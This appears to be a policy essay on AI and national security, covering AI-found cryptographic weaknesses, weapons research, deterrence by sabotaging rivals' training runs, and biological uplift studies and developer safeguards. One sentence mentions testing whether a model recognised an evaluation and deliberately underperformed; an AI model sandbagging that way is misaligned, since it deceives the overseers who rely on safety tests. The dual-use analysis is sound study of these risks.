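Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos become widely available, organisations will have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. Practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named speed of response as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats. CISA, the US civilian agency that helps others defend themselves, has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Senator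 Mark Warner, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risks for all organisations.

Defenders have their best opportunity in the months before attackers get an equally good model. A large cloud company can scan and repair its code and update its machines in that time. A small water utility may be unable to, because the maker of its equipment has gone out of business or because it can switch the equipment off only once a year. AI is likely to help the cloud company and hurt the utility, at least until someone replaces the old equipment or isolates it from other networks.

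A government that finds a software flaw must also choose whether to exploit it or get it fixed. An intelligence agency that keeps the flaw secret can use it against a rival, but leaves its own country's hospitals and power companies exposed. Better models weaken the case for secrecy, since a rival with a similar model may soon find the same flaw. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that rivals have already found them all. But an agency that once expected to keep a flaw to itself for years should now plan on much less time.

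## Research on codes, sensors and weapons

Like software flaws, scientific discoveries such as ways to break a code or detect a submarine are hard to keep from a rival with a similar AI model. A state can use some discoveries immediately, but others are worth little until someone has built and tested a machine based on them.

### Four stages of research

Research involves having an idea, testing it, checking the result and putting it to use, and AI speeds up each stage by a different amount. In mathematics and software, a model can often do the first three stages on a computer, as Claude did when it wrote machine-checked proofs about software libraries. But a new sensor, alloy or missile needs a laboratory, a test range and eventually a factory.

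Suppose a navy wants a new undersea sensor. The times and speed-ups here are invented:

| Stage | Time without AI | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 2 years | 10 times | 0.2 years |
| Test: build and try prototypes | 4 years | 2 times | 2 years |
| Check: long trials at sea | 3 years | 1.5 times | 2 years |
| Use: manufacture and install | 6 years | None | 6 years |
| Whole project | 15 years | About 1.5 times | 10.2 years |

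Producing ideas ten times faster makes the whole project only about one and a half times faster. Even if a model produced the idea instantly, the project would still take 10 years.

An attacker who finds a way to break a code can use it on intercepted messages as soon as a computer can run it, but defenders have to replace the code on millions of machines.

Few figures exist for the speed-up at each stage. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. People who expect a large speed-up cite AI's success in predicting experimental results and the prospect of automating the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment and evaluation. Sceptics point to basic weaknesses in the models and evidence that science has become less productive as the number of papers has grown.

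If AI speeds up generating ideas more than testing them, untested ideas will pile up. In the sensor example, the navy's researchers could come up with ten ideas in the time they once needed for one, but could build and test only two of them.

A model could ease that bottleneck by choosing which ideas to test. If better choices let a materials laboratory reach the same result with 10 furnace runs instead of 20, testing would take half as long, although each run would take the same time as before.

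### The lattice results

Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could break two widely used kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Peter Shor published the method of attack in 1994, but nobody has yet built a machine large enough to use it against real keys.

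The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to a given position, and only the key's owner knows a shortcut. Both standards keep keys short by building their lattices from blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern.

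On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal Claude model had found. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice-based cryptography. A proof-checking program verified the proofs.

The attack is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. "Quantum" means that it needs a quantum computer. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, n, which here is the size of each block:

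| n | Polynomial, such as n³ | Quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log₂ n) | Exponential, such as 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 512 | 2²⁷ | 2⁸¹ | 2⁵¹² |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

Cryptographers want an attacker's work to grow exponentially, so that a slightly larger key makes an attack much harder. Doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies exponential work by 2²⁵⁶, but quasi-polynomial work by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

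However, the table leaves out the number of blocks, k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time, without its smaller factors, as:

time = n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here poly(k) is a fixed polynomial in k, such as k². ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks for more security, which drastically increases the computation this attack needs. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical.

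The first reactions show how misleading growth rates can be. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the underlying problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm seemed impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's later note that the computation required also grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth.

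NIST assessed the research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Tsai also quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic had less "long-term confidence" in the two standards. Both positions are reasonable because the attack is unusable but shows that the algebraic pattern gives attackers something to exploit. CIRG expects improvements soon and considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

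The panel still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advises users to combine methods based on different mathematics and to design systems that let them swap methods quickly. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the repeating pattern, and the panel wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even slower ones.

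### The unpublished weaknesses

Two days later, the White House cyber office and two security agencies issued a separate warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use" (*Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, 2026). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but NSA (2026) told the owners of systems that handle classified information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

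Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some existing cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

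Nobody has officially named the affected methods. In its short statement of 3 December, NIST (2026) promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods but didn't say which were affected, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. That curve may be broken, but the public can't check Valsorda's inference or Schneier's source.

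"Broken" also means something different to cryptographers than to spies. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve without a quantum computer takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Suppose an attacker can do a billion billion operations a second, and someone finds a shortcut:

| Operations needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (no shortcut) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
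| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

A cryptographer would call the curve broken in either of the last two cases, but only the two-week case would be useful to a spy. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said they had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended moving quickly to new algorithms.

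### Messages recorded today

A spy agency doesn't need to break a code today to profit from it later. It can record encrypted messages and wait for a better method, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. A message is at risk if:

years it must stay secret > years until someone can break the code

Suppose a diplomat sends an encrypted cable in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years. If a rival records it and learns to break the encryption in 2036, the rival can read it 15 years too early. Adopting a new code in 2029 would protect messages sent from then on, but not those the rival has already recorded. AI research could lead to the encryption being broken sooner, without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

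Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, carry a different risk. An attacker who learns to forge them could pass off harmful software as a genuine update, but would gain little by forging a signature on a message that the recipient accepted years ago. NSA is especially concerned about devices whose built-in signature checks are difficult or impossible to change after purchase. A government that buys such devices now may have to physically replace them later.

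### What a warning gives away

If the companies published their methods, defenders would know what to replace and independent experts could judge how urgent the work was, but attackers would learn the methods too. The maker of a product with an ordinary software flaw can publish a repair along with the warning. A weakness in the mathematics, however, affects every product that relies on that mathematics, and owners may need years to replace them all.

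A vague warning helps attackers too, because it shows them that a search is worth the effort. A rival laboratory that wouldn't have used a month of computing power on elliptic curves may do so after reading Valsorda's inference. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites. This advice is practical for operators, but it also gives everyone else a strong clue about where to look for weaknesses.

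Aaronson recounts that before the lattice announcement, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash is a code computed from a text, and publishing it lets people prove later that they knew the text. Michael DeBono then broke the secrecy by using Gemini and Claude Fable to generate plausible titles until one matched. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess it, and models are very good at guessing technical titles.

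Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access and added safeguards against using their models for new attacks. They defend continued testing on the grounds that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it, and that stopping American research wouldn't stop anyone else's. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but CIRG also welcomes this kind of research. The panel wants laboratories to report failures as well, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort each attempt took, because a failed attack by a strong model is evidence that a system is sound.

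Keeping quiet about the weaknesses also does harm. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and take important systems down. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. The NSA will always face that suspicion because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

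### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

On 6 December VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It was unclear whether all of them did so. The article doesn't name its sources for the request.

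The NSA denied two days later that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its denial could be true even if it had asked for a pause in that one small field, so the report is credible but unconfirmed.

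Pausing the research would make the most sense if the main danger were theft, since nobody can steal a method that hasn't been developed. It would make less sense if rivals were close to the same discovery, because defenders would lose advance warning of it. Officials may have better evidence than the public about which is the case. A narrower request, to continue the research on isolated computers with fewer people, would address theft while preserving that warning.

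### The weapons laboratories

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. After the country stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories came to rely on computer simulations and smaller experiments. Much of that work suits a reasoning model, which can write simulation code, run it and look for patterns in the results.

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for all three laboratories to share. The planned uses included basic physics, disease research and protecting the power grid. They also included work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, which OpenAI staff with security clearances would review. The announcement contained no results.

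Livermore has described a more specific system, the Multi-Agent Design Assistant. A researcher describes a capsule of fusion fuel, a model turns the description into input for a physics simulation, and agents run many variations on a supercomputer. Fusion research could lead to a civilian energy source, and it also helps weapons scientists understand matter at extreme temperatures and pressures. The system speeds up generating designs and testing them in simulation. A promising capsule still has to work in a real experiment, because simulations can be wrong under conditions nobody has measured.

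Neither account measures uplift, and the most sensitive results would be secret. Pruet and colleagues note that in 2022 the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, had 128 guides to what is classified.

In an interview, Pat Fitch of Los Alamos worried about a state that goes quiet about its work while using AI to make real advances, such as fusion power. Outsiders have often inferred secret programmes from the people, buildings and materials those programmes require. If a small team with a data centre can do most of the early work, rivals may see nothing until testing begins. Weapons still need test sites and factories, so rivals would detect a weapons programme later than they do today, but well before anyone could use the weapons.

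### Submarines built for fifty years of science

How much AI speeds up research matters most for equipment that has to last for decades. In the missile-submarine scenario that Pruet and colleagues describe, undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030. The level of science in any later year is then what planners would have expected in:

equivalent year = 2030 + 10 × (actual year − 2030)

The last Columbia-class submarine is due to retire around 2080. Science would pass the level expected for that year as early as 2035, and by 2040 sensing would have reached the level that planners expected in 2130.

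The result depends almost entirely on the assumed tenfold speedup. If AI sped up the whole process only 1.5 times, as in the hypothetical sensor project, the 2080 level would arrive around 2063, about two decades after the submarine's first deployment. That would still be a serious problem, but the navy would have time to respond. Pruet and colleagues present the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

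Experts disagree about whether a tenfold speed-up is plausible. Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, argue that AI could even slow science by making better predictions from wrong theories, which would keep researchers using those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a substantial speed-up is getting stronger, but that speed-up could still be far less than tenfold.

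Physics also limits what a better sensor can do. The magnetic disturbance from a metal hull weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive could detect a submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. To watch an ocean, a state would need to build and maintain a large network of sensors and use software to separate hulls from natural magnetic noise. AI might help with that software sooner than with new materials, since researchers can test the software on recorded data.

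An enemy that wants to disarm a submarine fleet also has to find every vessel at about the same time. If ten submarines are at sea and the enemy has an independent 90% chance of locating each, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. Any it missed could still retaliate. However, the detections may not be independent, because one breakthrough could expose all the submarines at once. Navies can respond with decoys, weaker magnetic signatures and new patrol routes, and AI would speed up work on these too, but navies can't easily replace hulls they ordered twenty years earlier.

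### When a rival might strike first

A state that expects to fall behind can wait, or it can try to stop its rival. Pruet and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether gains from AI come gradually or suddenly. In a simple version, striking pays if:

(chance of falling behind if it waits − chance if it strikes) × loss from falling behind > cost of striking

Suppose a strike would cut a state's chance of falling behind from 80% to 40%, but the state would lose 20 units by striking, including the expected retaliation. If gains come gradually, falling behind means a loss of perhaps 10 units, because the weaker state can copy, adapt or find allies. The strike then prevents an expected loss of only 4 units, so the state waits. If one breakthrough would give the leader decisive power, falling behind might mean a loss of 100 units. The strike would then prevent an expected loss of 40 units,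 twice what the state would lose by striking.

The weaker state acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. If it thinks it has time to respond, it has less reason to attack. A leader that exaggerates its progress to impress investors or voters may therefore provoke an attack. Concealing progress avoids that danger only until somebody discovers the secret.

AI progress may also be uneven, with sudden gains in a few fields and slow ones elsewhere. Codebreaking seems to be a field where gains could be sudden. A state that could suddenly read its rival's messages would have a large advantage in a crisis, and the rival might not know its messages were being read. But the rival would still have its missiles and could change its codes, so this breakthrough would give less reason for war than one that revealed the location of every submarine.

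The leader, too, can either race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two sides roughly equal. Since AI brings economic as well as military benefits, Pruet and colleagues expect the leader to want to keep its lead in either case. It would therefore accept an agreement only if the agreement offered more than a lower risk of attack, or if it believed that risk was very high.

### Deterrence by sabotage

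In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it might gain weapons that make nuclear deterrence useless, for example by revealing every submarine, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a reckless project whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

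Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Rivals could secretly degrade a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. They consider such sabotage relatively easy and conclude that the great powers already live under this threat, which would deter any state from trying for sole control. To keep the arrangement stable, they propose clear rules about how sabotage might escalate, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them.

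Critics of the comparison with nuclear deterrence include Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a saboteur has to act before the other side succeeds, on uncertain evidence and without an obvious line to enforce. The same data centre may be used to train a dangerous system, serve office workers or search for new medicines.

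In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues that satellites can show a data centre's size and power supply but not a better algorithm running inside it, so a state could miss the project that matters or attack a harmless one. The cryptographic discoveries support this argument, since at least two American companies made them in secret and the public learned of them only when officials chose to disclose them. Foreign spies may have known more, but a deterrent that depends on espionage fails whenever the intelligence is wrong or incomplete.

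Sabotage may also achieve too little, because a company can keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume training on other machines. If an attack only cuts the chance of falling behind from 80% to 70%, it prevents an expected loss of 10 units even in the sudden case, but causes a loss of 20. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could lead to a loss far greater than 20 units, and that country may not believe a threat to do it. Secretly tampering with software is less likely to start a war, but the victim is also more likely to repair the damage and carry on.

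Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A state that fears repeated delays may decide that a secret race isn't worth the money, and inspections that both sides accept could reduce mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for openness about the largest data centres, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage. States are most tempted to threaten sabotage when progress is sudden and hidden, which is also when they are least likely to know what to attack.

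## Biological and chemical threats

To make a biological or chemical weapon, an attacker has to obtain materials, do laboratory work that often fails, and produce enough of the agent to cause harm. A reasoning model can help with parts of this, but how much it helps depends on which obstacle was stopping the attacker.

### Five barriers

A biological or chemical attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, the means to produce a harmful quantity, and enough secrecy to avoid being stopped. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, ample funds and its own buildings, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had intended.

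| Barrier | What a model can ease | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Finding, explaining and combining published research | Recognising which answers are wrong |
| Hands-on skill | Suggesting why an experiment failed | Practice at the bench |
| Materials | Very little | Suppliers who check customers and refuse orders |
| Scale | Some planning and calculation | Equipment, space and repeated testing |
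| Secrecy | Replacing a specialist who might have reported the plot | Purchases, accidents and chat records that investigators can find |

The barriers multiply. Suppose someone has an independent 30% chance of getting past each one:

chance of success = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If a model raises an attacker's chance of getting the necessary knowledge to 90%, the overall chance of success triples to 0.73%. If it also raises the chance of having the hands-on skill to 60%, the overall chance reaches about 1.5%, six times the original. Any one attacker would still almost certainly fail, but a government has to worry about everyone who might try.

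According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, states will probably gain less than novices in relative terms because they already have specialists and laboratories, though a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. For example, raising a lone novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% multiplies it by five but adds only 0.4 percentage points, while raising a state programme's chance from 40% to 50% increases it by only a quarter but adds ten percentage points. The review also highlights insiders, who already have authorised access to a laboratory and can bypass many checks.

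The right countermeasure depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends cutting off a lone attacker's access to information and materials. A state can mostly get round such restrictions, so other states have to deter it.

### Question tests and written plans

AI models have outscored human experts on difficult virology questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or safety-test report, for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists a score of 58% on a virology test with images, compared with an expert average of 22%.

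Open-ended laboratory decisions are harder for models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't seen that it was relevant.

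*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several studies that measured uplift. In a 2024 planning study, 15 teams wrote attack plans using either the web alone or the web and a language model, and plan quality didn't differ significantly (p = 0.64). Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts that year also found no significant uplift. Anthropic's later tests gave uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, without a statistical test.

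The largest reported effect comes from work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. According to the comparison of uplift studies, it included 57 novices and found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025.

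A newer trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is much less informative. Twenty novices wrote plans with either the new model Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Kimi group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and one outlier heavily influenced it. The trial doesn't support the developer's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift, because it compared the models only with each other, not with ordinary tools, and a sample of 20 could easily miss a real effect.

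Public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner still. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery system and it proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The system was a specialised design tool rather than a reasoning model, and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to assess Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero.

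### Novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether AI improves beginners' laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with minimal experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other half could use only the internet. Neither group had an instructor.

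| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result is very uncertain because so few people completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

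When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

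The result surprised subject experts and superforecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

### Why both kinds of result can be right

Experts write test questions in precise language and include the relevant facts, but a novice may not know what to ask, may leave out the detail that explains a failure, or may confidently follow a wrong answer. Participants in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

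Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat records and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND. They concentrated on one task that began with a choice people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choice, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used a combination that could work:

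12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%, but 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

The laboratory work was therefore less of an obstacle than it first seemed. If all 60 people who reached this stage had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who made the right choice may also have been better in the laboratory. Hands-on skill mattered too, since more than half of those who chose correctly still failed.

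Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better than the older ones did. The gap between test scores and laboratory results should narrow as models give novices reliable advice without expert prompting and as people get better at using them. Models that monitor the work through a camera, or laboratories that automate the delicate steps, would narrow it further.

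Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than another question test, but it would need to be larger. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

### How developers rate their models

Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risk into two levels. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 as a precaution because it isn't certain whether the model passes that threshold. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

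In June, Anthropic called that second judgment much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models and concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Tests of Mythos 5.1 found persistent weaknesses, including guesses presented as estimates, calculations wrong by a factor of ten and plans that ignored practical limits. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors.

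*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's November exercise with the next version. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were giving opinions, and no group worked without AI for comparison, so their answers aren't a reliable measure of uplift. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that the model remains below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what result would change its mind. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the evidence for Mythos 5.1, also notes that the decision depends on tests that need a lot of human work.

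Other companies use different scales, so the labels can't be used to rank one company's models against another's. OpenAI first gave a model its "High" rating for biological and chemical risk in July 2025, which means the model might help a novice create a known threat. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is for cybersecurity, not biology. Google assesses Gemini against its own capability levels, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also considers whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested and deliberately done badly.

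Anthropic sets safeguards for its models according to their ratings. For CB-1 models, software checks conversations in real time, approved users can apply for exemptions, Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around the rules, and security staff protect the model's weights from theft. The company added restrictions on dual-use biology for Mythos 5 and 5.1, although it hadn't rated them CB-2.

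Strict filters also block legitimate scientists. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because a determined attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic offers vetted biomedical organisations access to the less restricted version of its newest models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Such controls don't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

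Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, found through monitoring, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported a biological weapon. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder warns that no law required it to. The same research can serve medicine or a weapons programme, so these cases don't establish that any of the scientists intended harm.

### Protective uses

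**Outbreak detection.** The World Health Organization already runs a system that scans news and other public reports for signs of disease. Finding an outbreak early is valuable because cases can grow exponentially:

cases = starting cases × 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

If an outbreak doubles every three days, finding it nine days sooner means facing one-eighth as many cases. A reasoning model could read clinic notes in many languages and look for clusters of illness that are unusual for the season. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina sees AI changing both everyday public health and disease surveillance. There is still little public evidence that reasoning models find outbreaks sooner than existing systems.

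**Screening DNA orders.** Many companies that make DNA compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Gounder identifies gaps in the American rules for this screening. AI could help by checking whether an order fits the customer's stated research, but it could also help an attacker disguise an order. Anthropic tests its models for the ability to disguise orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten targets, and Anthropic cautions that a design that passes the test might not work.

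**Attribution.** After an outbreak, investigators have to work out whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Researchers have trained software to guess which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA, based on the laboratory's design habits. The software is still a research tool, and it would have difficulty identifying a secret laboratory whose work isn't in the training data. Better attribution would deter states more than lone attackers, because states have more reason to fear retaliation.

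**Vaccines and treatments.** In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine containing a protein designed by computer, though not by a reasoning model. Claims about newer systems call for caution. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a blogger with academic training in viruses that infect bacteria disputes a widely reported claim that AI had designed new viruses of this kind. The system had trained on many close relatives of its target, and the blogger also doubts the promised medical benefits.

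### Does defence gain as fast as attack?

Defenders have some clear advantages because they can work openly, share results and use restricted models that attackers can't legally get. In an Anthropic exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, general biologists with AI produced plans that graders couldn't reliably tell from those of specialist teams. This ability to replace specialists could greatly benefit a country that has few of them, but it would also help a weapons programme.

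But as with the navy's sensor, faster design doesn't shorten the later stages. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after safety testing that an attacker wouldn't need to do for a weapon. AI could save more time on diseases for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine, or by improving trials and manufacturing.

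Some people expect the danger to remain limited because an attacker would still face physical obstacles. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, particularly since its organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. The trial also lends their view some support, because more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task the organisers had expected beginners to find difficult. But far fewer completed the whole sequence, so success at one step is only weak evidence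 that a novice could complete the full project.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold laboratory uplift. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if other barriers still stop many attackers. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the forecasters had already overestimated how much AI would help the novices in 2025.

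A lack of skill and materials probably still stops most lone attackers, but inexperience has become a less reliable safeguard since the summer of 2025 because models have stopped making some of the errors that held novices back. Controls on materials and DNA orders don't depend on models giving bad advice, so they are a safer choice for the next layer of protection.

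## Errors, manipulation and misaligned goals

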